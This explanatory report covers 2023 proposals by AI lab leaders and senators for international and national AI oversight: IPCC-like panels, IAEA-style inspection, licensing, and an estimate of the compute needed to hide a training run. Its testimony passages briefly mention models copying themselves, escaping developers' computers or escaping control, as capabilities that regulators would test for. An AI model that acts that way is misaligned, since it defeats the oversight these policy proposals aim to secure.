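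Suleyman and Bremmer wanted at least three new arrangements. A scientific panel like the IPCC would establish the facts. The United States and China would agree on limits, perhaps policed by a third party, and would monitor advanced chips and data centres using methods from arms control. A Geotechnology Stability Board would respond to emergencies. If somebody uploaded an extremely dangerous model, the board would have the power to take it down or to direct national authorities to do so. They accepted that this meant "some level of online censorship".

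Rejecting the nuclear comparison is fairly consistent with proposing arms-control inspections, because inspectors can count chips and visit data centres, while the board would deal with the software they can't count. The difficulty is with the board. Suleyman and Bremmer modelled it on the Financial Stability Board, where central banks, finance ministries and regulators watch for threats to the world's financial system. That body coordinates national authorities but cannot give them binding orders, so the AI version would need much greater powers. It would also have to act before people downloaded an AI model. If AI is as easy to copy as the essay argues, a takedown order might often come too late.

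In the essay, Suleyman, who ran an AI company himself, also wanted technology companies to attend international summits and sign any agreements, with governments keeping a final veto. He and Bremmer defended this on practical grounds, arguing that only the companies understood and controlled the technology, but they also warned governments against regulatory capture. They called voluntary pledges, including the one Inflection had just made to the White House, "no substitute" for binding law.

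By October Suleyman was promoting only the scientific panel. In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman 2023), he and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, proposed an International Panel on AI Safety. It would report regularly on which models existed, what they could do and where they might be in three years. It would not do original research or propose policies, which they thought would keep it cheap and free of conflicts of interest. They presented it as an "above all achievable" step for the Bletchley summit, and warned against rushing into "over-regulating" before lawmakers understood AI.

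Eight days later Amodei signed a fuller version, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023), as did Bremmer and Schmidt. The proposal lists seven design principles, one of which is to "avoid acquiring regulatory or policymaking authority". The panel would also protect companies' intellectual property, so that they would feel comfortable sharing detailed information, and would have its own stable funding.

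The October proposal that governments received before Bletchley would bind nobody, but this does not mean its authors opposed enforcement. Amodei had asked the Senate for mandatory testing in July, Suleyman's August plan had included a scientific panel alongside stronger measures, and the October authors hoped that the panel would "pave the way for further cooperation".

One weakness in the comparison with the IPCC is that climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission, but outsiders can't measure an unreleased model unless its developer lets them. The panel would have had no power to demand access. Suleyman and Schmidt thought that a trusted body would create an expectation of openness, and that it could collect public information where companies refused full access. This might have been useful, but public information would be scarcest for the new, secret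 models that governments most needed to know about.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, opposed even a panel without powers after Schmidt endorsed the idea at a forum in Washington. CEI's *Ex Google CEO’s Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence* calls the idea a potential "historic mistake" and quotes the economist James Broughel, who objected that the IPCC itself had been widely criticized for its assessment reports.

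### Clark at the Security Council

Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark addressed the United Nations Security Council on 18 July 2023. He told the council that "we cannot leave the development of artificial intelligence solely to private sector actors", and that governments had to build up their own expertise. *AI Safety and Corporate Power* (Clark, 2023) contains the speech and a short preface.

Clark was unusually direct about the power of companies such as his own. He asked the council to think of AI as a kind of human labour that can be bought at the speed of a computer and that gets cheaper and more capable over time. He said a small group of firms was producing this labour and would gain political influence by selling it. In the preface he wrote that solving the safety problem "may not mean much" if the concentration of power then made societies unstable. OpenAI's plan for an agency, by contrast,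 was almost entirely about the dangers of the systems themselves.

His proposal was narrower than the problem he described. He wanted governments to invest in ways of testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities, misuse and other flaws. He said that there were no standards or even best practices for testing frontier systems, so governments could not easily hold developers to account, and that developers knew more than the officials they dealt with. He did not call for a new agency, although António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a global AI watchdog that same month.

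Clark favored starting small because he predicted that any failed approach to regulation would "start with grand policy ideas" that nobody had backed with good measurements. This is quite a good objection to an IAEA for AI, since its inspectors would have had no agreed test to run at a laboratory in 2023. It is a weaker objection to starting negotiations, because governments could have developed the tests while they discussed the agency.

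### Microsoft's licences

Microsoft proposed the most detailed plan for enforcement, which was mainly national. Smith (2023), in *Governing AI*, endorsed Altman's call for licences and proposed a new government agency to issue them. The plan divides the AI industry into layers. Existing law would cover most applications, so a bank that used AI to discriminate illegally in mortgage lending would still be liable. Developers of "highly capable" models would need a licence, as would operators of the data centres that run them.

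To keep its licence, a developer might have to

- notify the regulator before a large training run,
- assess the model for dangerous or unexpected capabilities,
- let internal and external experts test it before release, and
- monitor it afterwards.

Data-centre operators would meet security standards and, for sensitive uses, verify their customers' identities, as banks do to prevent money laundering. They might also report any use of computing power large enough to suggest that a major model was being trained. This would give the regulator a second source of information if the developer did not report the training itself. OpenAI's founders had only touched on this idea when they suggested tracking compute.

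Smith was also more practical than OpenAI about the threshold. He called training compute an imperfect measure but suggested using it at first, then replacing it with a measure of capability "in short order".

The international part is much less detailed. Smith wrote that national measures "alone will not be sufficient", and that it was "trivial" to move a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from one country to another. His licensing plan addresses this only by offering a "footing for international cooperation" between countries with similar goals. A developer who disliked the licence could presumably move the weights to a country that did not share those goals.

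Microsoft also had money at stake. It had built OpenAI's supercomputer in Iowa, with more than 10,000 advanced processors, and it rented out the kind of data centres that would need a licence. Large operators usually meet such requirements more easily than small ones. Smith partly addressed this concern by writing that developers should have several licensed providers to choose from and should be able to qualify with their own facilities.

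### Four institutions in a DeepMind paper

Most of these proposals came with little discussion of what might go wrong. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published in July, went much further. Three of its 11 authors worked at Google DeepMind, and the others included Bengio and Miles Brundage of OpenAI. They identified eight jobs that international bodies might do, such as research, setting standards and monitoring compliance, and grouped them into four possible institutions. They did not claim that this grouping was the best or that all four institutions were needed.

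**A Commission on Frontier AI** would bring experts together to agree on the opportunities and risks, much as the IPCC does for climate. The main difficulty is a shortage of science. The latest IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 papers and the work of 234 scientists from 66 countries, and nothing comparable existed for advanced AI. Experts did not even agree on whether the risk of extinction was real. As evidence, the paper cites both the extinction statement and a June *Nature* editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Governments could also more easily push the experts towards convenient conclusions if the experts had no established body of research to rely on. Ho and colleagues thought smaller, less formal panels might keep up with AI better. Suleyman's group proposed its panel three months later, and its emphasis on independence answers only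 part of this criticism.

**An Advanced AI Governance Organization** would set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. Of the four, it is the closest to the agency OpenAI proposed, but the paper considers a range of monitoring options, not just inspection. The least intrusive is for countries to report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement. A stricter option is for an organisation to check that each country has adopted and enforces good rules, as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) does for air safety. The most intrusive is for inspectors to visit large data centres. It is harder to get countries to agree to more intrusive monitoring.

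Standard-setting is also slow, and a definition of a frontier model may be out of date by the time a committee agrees on it. Countries need a reason to join, too. Ho and colleagues suggested offering members access to AI technology or computing power, or refusing AI imports from countries without a certificate, just as countries can close their airspace to flights from places that fail ICAO's standards.

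A Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or develop advanced AI and share it with countries that could not afford to build their own. The paper compares it with Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries. But a general-purpose system useful for medicine may also be useful for weapons, so sharing the benefits could spread the dangers. The paper also expresses doubt that access would achieve much in places without the necessary education and infrastructure, and questions whether other development aid would do more good.

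An AI Safety Project would resemble CERN, with leading researchers, substantial computing power and access to AI companies' models. Companies might refuse that access for fear that someone would copy the models, their most valuable asset. The project might also draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can work on new systems during development. Letting researchers hold posts in both places would reduce this problem.

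In the paper's summary table, Ho and colleagues marked monitoring and control of inputs such as chips as only "maybe" useful for ensuring that developers build AI safely, but gave both a firm "yes" for managing geopolitical risks. They reason that standards and technical help may be enough for a country that wants to regulate well, while inspection becomes important when countries fear that regulating their own companies will let a rival get ahead. On this view, the case for something like an IAEA depends heavily on relations between governments, which OpenAI's founders had barely written about.

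### Meta's dissent

Two senior people at Meta publicly rejected this line of argument. LeCun thought the danger was imaginary. Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, quotes him in June calling an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". He told the BBC that AI researchers mostly responded to such prophecies by "face palming", according to CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In October he told the Financial Times that current systems learned less well than a cat and that regulating AI research would be "incredibly counterproductive", according to PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*.

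Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former deputy prime minister of Britain, focused more on timing. Taylor (2023), in *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually*, reports a July interview with Clegg, just after Meta announced that it would release its Llama 2 model to the public for free. He said that the warnings concerned models that "don't currently exist", and that existing ones were "in many ways" quite stupid, since they only guessed the next word. Before the Bletchley summit, he compared the fear of AI to earlier panics about video games, radio and the bicycle. Hogg (2023), in *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*, adds that he pointed to old forecasts that truck drivers would have disappeared by then, though the United States was short of them.

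Clegg and Altman agreed that the systems of 2023 were not very dangerous, but they disagreed about whether governments should prepare rules for systems that nobody had built. Some predictions about AI, such as the one about truck drivers, came too early, but they could still come true.

Meta had a particular reason to care about open release. A company cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them, and an agency that restricted deployment might ban the practice altogether. The Irish Times' *Talk of AI dangers has ‘run ahead of the technology’* (2023) reports that Wendy Hall, who co-chaired the British government's review of AI, compared Meta's release to giving people a template for a nuclear bomb. Clegg maintained that Llama 2 was safer than any other openly released language model. LeCun saw open models as a protection against a few companies controlling AI. The Decoder's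 *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reports that he blamed the calls for regulation on a "superiority complex" among leading companies that trusted only themselves to develop AI safely.

At the end of October, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by name of "massive corporate lobbying". In a CNBC interview carried by NBC Chicago, Hassabis denied that DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture. Emad Mostaque had signed the extinction statement even though his company, Stability AI, also released models openly, so the disagreement was not simply between open and closed companies.

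### The proposals side by side

Only OpenAI's founders and Suleyman, in his August essay, asked for an international body with enforcement powers. Hassabis mentioned audits as a distant possibility, and Microsoft wanted a national agency to handle enforcement.

| Leader | Body proposed | Powers | Stated urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI (May) | International authority like the IAEA | Inspect, require audits, test, restrict deployment | Needed "eventually"; leave current models alone |
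| Smith, Microsoft (May) | New national agency | License models and data centres | Start now with existing safety guidelines; define the threshold in "the months ahead" |
| Clark, Anthropic (July) | No new body; governments build their own expertise | Test and evaluate models | Invest in testing before attempting larger policies |
| Suleyman, Inflection, with Bremmer (August) | Scientific panel, US–China arrangement and Geotechnology Stability Board | Monitor chips and data centres; take down dangerous models | "There is no time to waste" |
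| Suleyman and Amodei, with Schmidt and others (October) | International Panel on AI Safety | Gather and publish facts; no regulatory authority | "Pressing need" for new thinking |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind (October) | Panel like the IPCC, then a CERN for AI safety, then perhaps an IAEA | Reports and research; audits "one day" | Act immediately, beginning with the panel |
| LeCun and Clegg, Meta (June to November) | None | None | Regulation is premature |

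## What did lab leaders tell the US Senate about licences?

Congress could have licensed American developers without the treaty that an IAEA-like agency would have needed. Two lab leaders testified before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law in 2023, Altman on 16 May and Amodei on 25 July. Altman asked for licensing, under which companies would need government permission to build or release certain models, and the government could withdraw that permission. Amodei asked for compulsory safety tests.

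The senators were receptive. Several regretted that Congress had done so little about social media, and Dick Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them. DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* notes that two committees of the European Parliament had backed draft AI rules a week before Altman appeared.

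### Altman's three points

In his opening statement, Altman suggested only that the government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements for models above a threshold of capability. He was firmer under questioning from senators. When Lindsey Graham pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence, Altman agreed that an agency should license AI tools and be able to take the licence away. John Kennedy then asked each witness for two or three rules they would make as "queen or king for a day". Altman gave a three-part answer, recorded in the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

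- A new agency would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", withdraw licences where necessary and enforce safety standards.
- The standards would concentrate on dangerous capabilities. A model would have to pass specific tests before release, for example on whether it can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers.
- Independent experts, as well as the company and the agency, would audit whether the model met the standards.

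Altman told Mazie Hirono that he had in mind licences for systems approaching AGI, which might take a long time to arrive. He did not want licences for what models could already do. When Jon Ossoff asked him to define the threshold, he said an amount of compute would be easiest but he preferred a list of capabilities. His examples were a model that can change people's beliefs or behaviour, and one that can help create new biological agents.

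The first example fits badly with what Altman told Hirono. Earlier in the hearing he had named these models' ability to manipulate and persuade as one of his greatest concerns, so a threshold based on that ability might have covered GPT-4. But he was improvising, and had asked to send Ossoff a considered answer instead.

Six days before OpenAI published its proposal, Senator Durbin asked Altman how an international authority could regulate everyone fairly. Altman admitted that the idea sounded naive, but he cited the IAEA as a precedent. He argued that because the United States has power over the few companies that can supply the chips for training large models, it could set standards that other countries would need to join. When Senator Graham objected that no such scheme would work without China, Altman replied that it did not have to be a world organisation, as long as some set of controls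 had global effect.

This is quite different from the authority proposed in OpenAI's post, because the rules would spread outwards from Washington. The threat to withhold chips was also weakest against the country Graham most wanted to influence, because that country already couldn't buy the most advanced ones.

Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, asked about the six-month pause. Altman, who had been vague about the timing in April, said OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months. But he opposed a "calendar-clock pause" because he didn't know what would happen when the six months ended. He wanted audits and safety standards instead.

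### What Altman put in writing

Altman's written testimony for the hearing was softer than his spoken answers. He wrote that the government should consider "licensing or registration requirements". Registration is weaker than licensing, because a company that registers a model only informs the government, which has no power to refuse. He also suggested that officials bring together a broad range of experts to write the standards and keep them up to date, and that policymakers examine "potential intergovernmental oversight mechanisms", but he did not ask for a new agency.

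In *Questions for the Record*, his answers of 22 June to senators' follow-up questions, Altman (2023) supported registration, disclosure and licensing together, but only for "future generations" of the most capable models. Licence holders might have to assess a model's risks before release and adopt the best available security. He compared this with licensing in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. He left open how to define the models covered and how to spare smaller firms unnecessary rules.

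Kennedy had also asked for a specific list of the tests that a model must pass before release, which is what Altman had proposed in the hearing. Altman replied with a description of OpenAI's own procedure. A safety board reviewed models that were likely to be much more capable than earlier ones. Sometimes the company set a numerical target, such as the share of requests in a risky category that the model should refuse. At other times the staff judged whether their understanding of the risks had "converged" enough. This was probably an honest account of the state of the art, but a regulator could not have refused anyone a licence on the basis of it, because it gives no fixed mark that a model can fail. (By May 2025, Altman was warning senators against requiring government approval before release.)

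### IBM's objection and Marcus's larger plan

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, sat beside Altman in May and disagreed with him about the agency. She wanted "precision regulation", IBM's term for regulating particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. A company that used AI in elections, for example, would have to disclose the data behind the system and how well it performed. She thought existing regulators could enforce such rules sooner than a new one could.

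Chris Coons replied that those regulators lacked the money and the legal powers, and Montgomery agreed. Hirono raised another objection that is harder to answer. The same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, so a regulator who looks only at uses may have nothing to check until somebody misuses it. Montgomery made some concessions, telling Graham that some AI tools might need a licence and Cory Booker that she could imagine a need for a specialised agency.

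The third witness, Gary Marcus, is an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who has founded AI companies and often criticises the industry. He wanted more regulation than Altman did, modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medicines before doctors can prescribe them. A developer would have to show that a product's benefits outweighed its harms, and an agency would monitor the product after release and could recall it. Marcus wanted both a Cabinet-level organisation in the United States and an international agency. He thought companies might welcome an international agency, since otherwise they might have to train a separate model for each of about 190 countries.

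Marcus was mainly concerned about products that reach around 100 million people without outside review. A rule based on the number of users would have applied to ChatGPT immediately, whereas the licence Altman proposed would have applied only once there was a more capable model.

### Amodei's tests

Amodei testified to the subcommittee four days after the companies made their voluntary commitments to the White House. Its Democratic chairman, Richard Blumenthal, called those commitments "unspecific and unenforceable". He had concluded that the country needed some kind of regulatory agency, and he said licences for companies engaged in high-risk AI development were among the ideas gaining support in both parties.

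In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, Amodei (2023) grouped the risks by when he expected them. He described bias and misinformation as present risks, and highly autonomous systems that might threaten humanity as a long-term one. He wanted senators to focus on the period two to three years ahead, when AI might help people misuse science, above all biology.

Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to study whether AI models could help people cause biological harm. Some of the steps involved require knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. The researchers found that current models could supply the knowledge for some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei wrote that "a straightforward extrapolation" suggested a substantial risk that models would supply it for all of them within two to three years, unless developers added safeguards.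 In the hearing he told Hawley to aim for 2025 or 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024".

Outsiders could not easily judge the evidence behind this forecast. Amodei gave only a very general summary and offered senators private briefings, which is reasonable when the details could help an attacker. But the step from "some" to "all" is large, and he did not explain how his team had measured progress between them.

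He made three recommendations.

1. The United States should secure the AI supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the finished models on the servers of companies like his. Frontier developers should have to meet strict cybersecurity standards.
2. New and more powerful models should have to pass safety tests, both at regular checkpoints during training and before release. Tests for biological, cyber and radiological misuse would come first, and others could measure whether a system might escape control.
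3. The government should pay for research on measurement, because the science of testing AI was "in its infancy". He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that specialises in measurement, oversee the work.

Amodei did not ask for licences in his written testimony, but requiring every powerful model to pass a test before release would let the government block releases, which is much of what a licence would achieve. One difference is that approval would apply to a particular model, as it does to a type of aircraft, so a company would need it again for each new model. Amodei also cared less than Altman about who ran the scheme. He was "very agnostic" about whether to create a new agency or extend the powers of existing ones, according to the transcript of his hearing, also titled *Oversight of A.I.* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024).

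Amodei was more open than Altman, who had presented slower American progress only as a danger to avoid. Amodei wrote that because AI systems were so difficult to control, rigorous standards might substantially slow AI development, and that "this may be a necessary outcome". Few chief executives say this to legislators about a law they recommend for their own industry. He hoped that companies would compete to solve the safety problems instead.

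Amodei cited competition with China and other adversaries to argue for all his recommendations. He thought that if the United States gave up AI, it would hand the technology's power to countries that did not share American values. He argued that chip controls and better security would preserve the American lead, giving the country "enough breathing room" to impose strict rules on its own companies. Altman had warned in May that regulation might let China catch up, and Amodei's first recommendation was meant to prevent that.

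Amodei's argument depends on the size of the American lead over China. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, testified alongside him and thought people had slightly overstated the Chinese threat. Russell had visited the main Chinese institutions a month earlier and found mostly copies of American systems, not nearly as good as the originals. If Russell was right, the lead in 2023 was large enough to allow strict rules. Amodei did not explain what should happen to the rules if the lead shrank, which would matter a great deal if a rival got close just as the models became dangerous.

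### Where Bengio and Russell went further

Yoshua Bengio, who testified with Amodei and Russell, asked explicitly for licences. Both organisations and people would need them, and holders would have to evaluate and reduce potential harm and allow independent audits. He wanted governments to prevent the release of more large models whose weights anyone can download. He also wanted an agreement with China on basic safety rules, whereas Amodei had mainly discussed how to stay ahead of adversaries. Bengio estimated that the right regulation might make a rogue AI about 100 times less likely, but did not show how he had calculated this. He added that bad actors would ignore the rules, so governments should also fund research on defences.

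Russell supported licences, third-party tests, a national agency and an international coordinating body. His own most radical proposal was compulsory recall. If a system broke certain rules, the government would remove it from the market until its developer could show that it would never break them again. The rules would forbid acts ranging from helping terrorists build biological weapons to defaming a real person.

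Russell's rule on defamation alone might have forced every language model off the market, because no company could guarantee that its model would never make a false accusation. Marcus had told the same subcommittee about a chatbot that falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. Russell knew developers would call his standard too hard to meet and said this was "no excuse". He wanted the threat of going out of business to push companies towards systems they understood. Amodei agreed that the government needed some way to recall a model if the tests turned out to be wrong, but he wanted to catch most problems before release.

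### One model under four kinds of rule

The witnesses often mentioned registration, audits, licences and liability together, although the four give a government very different powers. Suppose a company plans a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, twice the example threshold that Anderljung and colleagues suggested that July in *Frontier AI Regulation*. No one knows that the finished model will be able to explain a difficult step in making a dangerous virus.

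Under registration, the company tells the government before training starts. It might report the planned amount of compute, the location of the data centre and, later, the results of its own tests. Officials then know that the model exists and whom to call, but they can't forbid the training run or the release. At this stage, nobody knows about the virus.

When a rule requires audits, independent experts examine the model, but they need the right skills to discover what it can do. Blumenthal understood that one company had used graduate students for the kind of biological testing that Anthropic had hired leading specialists to do. Auditors may also miss problems. Amodei thought it was hard to find every bad behaviour without first releasing a model widely. If auditors do find and report a problem, the company can still release the model unless another rule forbids it.

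A licence provides that other rule. The company might need one licence to train the model and another to release it. Once the auditors report the problem, the regulator refuses the second licence until the company fixes it. If the auditors miss the problem and a user discovers it a month after release, the regulator withdraws the licence and the company has to switch the model off.

Under a liability system, a company can release a model without permission, but if somebody uses it to start an outbreak, the victims can sue the company. Hawley preferred this approach and proposed a federal right for anyone harmed by AI to sue the developer. Its main advantage is that legislators don't have to predict which capabilities will be dangerous, because the company that knows the model best has a financial reason to look for them. However, victims are compensated only after the outbreak, and a large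 enough disaster would cost more than the company could pay. Marcus added that lawsuits can take a decade.

Altman wrote that a liability law should divide responsibility among developers, the businesses that build on their models, and users, according to what each controlled. A court should consider whether the developer had reasonable safeguards and whether the user had deliberately got around them. This seems fair for ordinary harm, but in the virus case the victims might get nothing, because the person most to blame would be a terrorist with no money to pay them.

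Anderljung and colleagues, who included staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, described the fullest version of such a scheme, combining several of these tools. Under their proposal, experts from inside and outside government would develop safety standards, companies would register and report their frontier models, and some mechanism would make companies comply. The initial standards would require developers to assess risks before release, let outsiders examine the model, use the results to decide whether to release it, and keep monitoring it afterwards.

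For the third block, Anderljung and colleagues considered voluntary compliance, a supervisory authority with the power to punish violations, and licences for deploying or even developing a model. They thought licences would probably be excessive for the systems of 2023 but might become justified if future models threatened public safety on a large scale. They favoured acting before release because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to stop people from misusing a released model, and models can spread quickly. Each of these problems makes it riskier to rely on lawsuits.

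### The case against licences

Most of the main objections came up at the two hearings, some from people who wanted licences. Altman raised the first when Peter Welch asked about the perils of an agency, saying that a rule OpenAI could handle might crush a smaller company. Marcus called this regulatory capture and described a version in which the government appears to act, nothing really changes, and the paperwork keeps "the little players" out.

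The usual reply was that a threshold would spare small developers, but a threshold does nothing about concentration among the largest. Booker worried that a few companies would control AI as they had controlled social media. Altman replied that few companies could afford to build the most advanced models anyway, which had dangers but also meant the government would have fewer developers to watch. He may have been right about the cost, but a regulator who finds it convenient to supervise five companies has little reason to help a sixth, so the licence could make permanent a concentration that competition might have reduced.

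Another objection is that licensing could stop developers from publishing the weights of powerful models. No one can recall published weights, so the regulator would have to decide everything before release, and a cautious one might always refuse. That would be a great loss to researchers who study such models and businesses that run them on their own machines.

Altman wanted to exempt less capable open models, though he noted that even a small model could do great harm. Bengio said he had defended open source throughout his career but had come to think that a tiny minority of programs were too dangerous to publish. A criminal could very cheaply adapt a model that had cost $100 million to train. Blumenthal said a group had already modified the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce sexual images of people without their consent. This harm is real but quite different from a biological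 attack, and the model would probably have been far below any frontier threshold. The example supports rules on certain uses, as Montgomery proposed, better than it supports licences for frontier models.

Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, told the May witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but without money and scientific knowledge "you guys will run circles around them". In July, Russell estimated that about $10 billion a month was going into start-ups working on AGI, roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, and said no government agency could match that funding.

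Hawley concluded that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". Blumenthal shared the worry but still wanted an agency, with private lawsuits as a check on it. This combination is stronger than either part alone, since a captured agency cannot stop citizens from suing. Amodei wanted to fund the science of measurement first, because without it any regulator would be a "rubber stamp". Russell wanted to put the burden of proof on the companies, so that the agency would not need to understand a model better than its developer did. The agency would still need enough experts to recognise a bad proof.

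### Google's alternative and the September forum

In comments to the US Commerce Department in June 2023, Google recommended a "hub-and-spoke" system instead of a new "Department of AI". NIST would be the hub and would give technical guidance to the existing regulators of banking, health care and other industries, who understood how AI was likely to go wrong in their industries. This was close to IBM's position and had the same gap. A health regulator could check an AI system that reads X-rays, but no existing regulator was responsible for a general-purpose model that might help someone make a virus.

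By the summer, OpenAI and Microsoft were asking Congress for licences, Anthropic wanted compulsory tests under NIST or any other body that could start quickly, and Google and IBM preferred to rely on existing regulators. Blumenthal and Hawley also backed licences in early September, when they published an outline for a law that would have an independent body license the developers of sophisticated general-purpose models and would let people harmed by AI sue.

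On 13 September Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the Senate, held the first of his AI Insight Forums, a series of private meetings between senators and invited experts. Altman, Pichai, Nadella, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta attended, together with trade unionists and civil rights advocates. Hawley refused to go and compared it to a cocktail party for big technology companies. Schumer told reporters afterwards that everyone in the room had raised a hand when he asked whether the government needed to play a role in regulating AI. But people could have raised a hand whether they favoured guidance from NIST, as Google did, or a revocable licence, as Altman did, and the participants did not agree on whether to create a new agency.

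## Would an agency modelled on the IAEA work for AI?

OpenAI's founders used the IAEA's name as shorthand for strict inspection. In one respect the comparison is better than many nuclear experts thought in 2023, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips that inspectors could count. But the IAEA has never had authority over the weapons of the great powers, and an agency for AI would have to start with the United States and China.

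### How the IAEA works

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. Its statute opened for signature in October 1956, and the agency began work the following year. Under the statute, the agency should "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for military purposes. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Eisenhower also wanted to make nuclear technology legitimate despite its risks and to draw public attention away from its military side.

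At first the agency could inspect only what it had supplied or arranged, and anything else a country asked it to check. It made its first inspection agreement in 1959, with Canada, according to the Arms Control Association. Inspection became compulsory for most of the world only under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, 13 years after the agency opened. The treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept "safeguards", the agency's term for its checks, on all its nuclear material.

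The five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such duty. They voluntarily let the IAEA inspect some civilian sites, but their weapons are outside the system. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards at ten selected facilities in the five countries combined, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency.

IAEA safeguards resemble a financial audit. Each country declares what nuclear material it has and where it keeps it. Inspectors compare the operators' records with the country's reports, check the material itself, and install cameras and tamper-proof seals, as the agency explains in its overview of the system.

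The agency also has to decide how large a discrepancy matters. It uses a unit called the "significant quantity", which is roughly enough material for one bomb. The IAEA's safeguards glossary sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) in highly enriched uranium. Iran, for example, had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% before Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. At 60%, that stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or slightly more than ten significant quantities.

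How often inspectors need to visit depends on how quickly a country could turn stolen material into bomb parts. The glossary estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, 1 to 3 months for spent fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. The IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that it aimed to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month.

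Iraq exposed the main weakness of this method, which was that inspectors mostly checked what a country had declared. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol* recounts that Iraq carried out part of a secret weapons programme in buildings next to those inspectors were visiting. In response, the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol in 1997. Countries that accept it must report on everything from uranium mines to exports of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can visit undeclared places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and test for traces of nuclear material. The protocol is optional, but 138 countries had brought it into force by the end of 2021.

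When IAEA inspectors find a violation, they report it to the agency's director general, who informs its 35-country board. The board then reports it to the United Nations Security Council. The agency itself can do little more than withdraw its help, ask for its materials back and suspend a member's privileges.

Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, shows how much depends on the great powers once the agency has reported a country to the Security Council. After it reported Iran in the 2000s, sanctions led to negotiations and to a deal that took effect in 2016, under which Iran accepted extensive inspections. The United States withdrew two years later. On 9 September 2026 the agency's board reported Iran to the council again, 15 months after finding it in breach of its obligations. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, thinks the council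 is unlikely to act, because Russia and China are Iran's allies and can veto any measure. At the time, Iran was keeping inspectors out of its bombed enrichment plants.

### What would take the place of plutonium?

Supporters of an IAEA-like agency usually treat AI chips as the equivalent of plutonium and enriched uranium, and base the rest of the comparison on that.

| Nuclear energy | AI | How well they match |
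|---|---|---|
| Plutonium and enriched uranium | Advanced chips | Both are hard to make, but companies trade chips openly and training does not use them up |
| Enrichment plants and reactors | Data centres | Both are large, fixed and easy to find if they use a lot of power |
| Enriching uranium | Training a model | Both can take months, but training leaves no radioactive trace |
| A bomb | A finished model's weights | Anyone who obtains the weights can copy them almost for free |
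| Generating electricity | Answering customers' questions | The chips that serve customers can often also train models |

The IAEA also promotes peaceful nuclear energy, and under the NPT, countries that give up nuclear weapons keep a right to it. An AI agency could similarly offer access to models or computing power to countries that accept inspection.

The comparison is much weaker when it comes to which countries would be inspected. The NPT made inspection binding on states that had promised not to build a bomb and largely exempted the five that already had one. An exact copy for AI would send inspectors to countries without a frontier developer and let them visit American and Chinese laboratories only by invitation. OpenAI wanted an authority over the leading projects, so its IAEA for superintelligence would have needed the power to inspect those laboratories without an invitation, which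 the real IAEA lacks in the five exempted states.

### A hidden training run

Suppose a company wants to secretly train a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the 2023 US executive order. Assume each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, which many developers used in 2023 and 2024.

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the run takes about 2.9 million chip-days. To finish in 100 days, the company needs about 29,000 chips.

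Scher, Abecassis and colleagues write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, 29,000 would cost about $900 million. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and its share of the other equipment, the site would draw about 40 megawatts. A purchase of that size would appear in the chip makers' sales records, and the building would need a substantial grid connection or its own power plant. The company could use fewer chips, but the same work would take more than nine months with 10,000 chips and almost eight years with 1,000.

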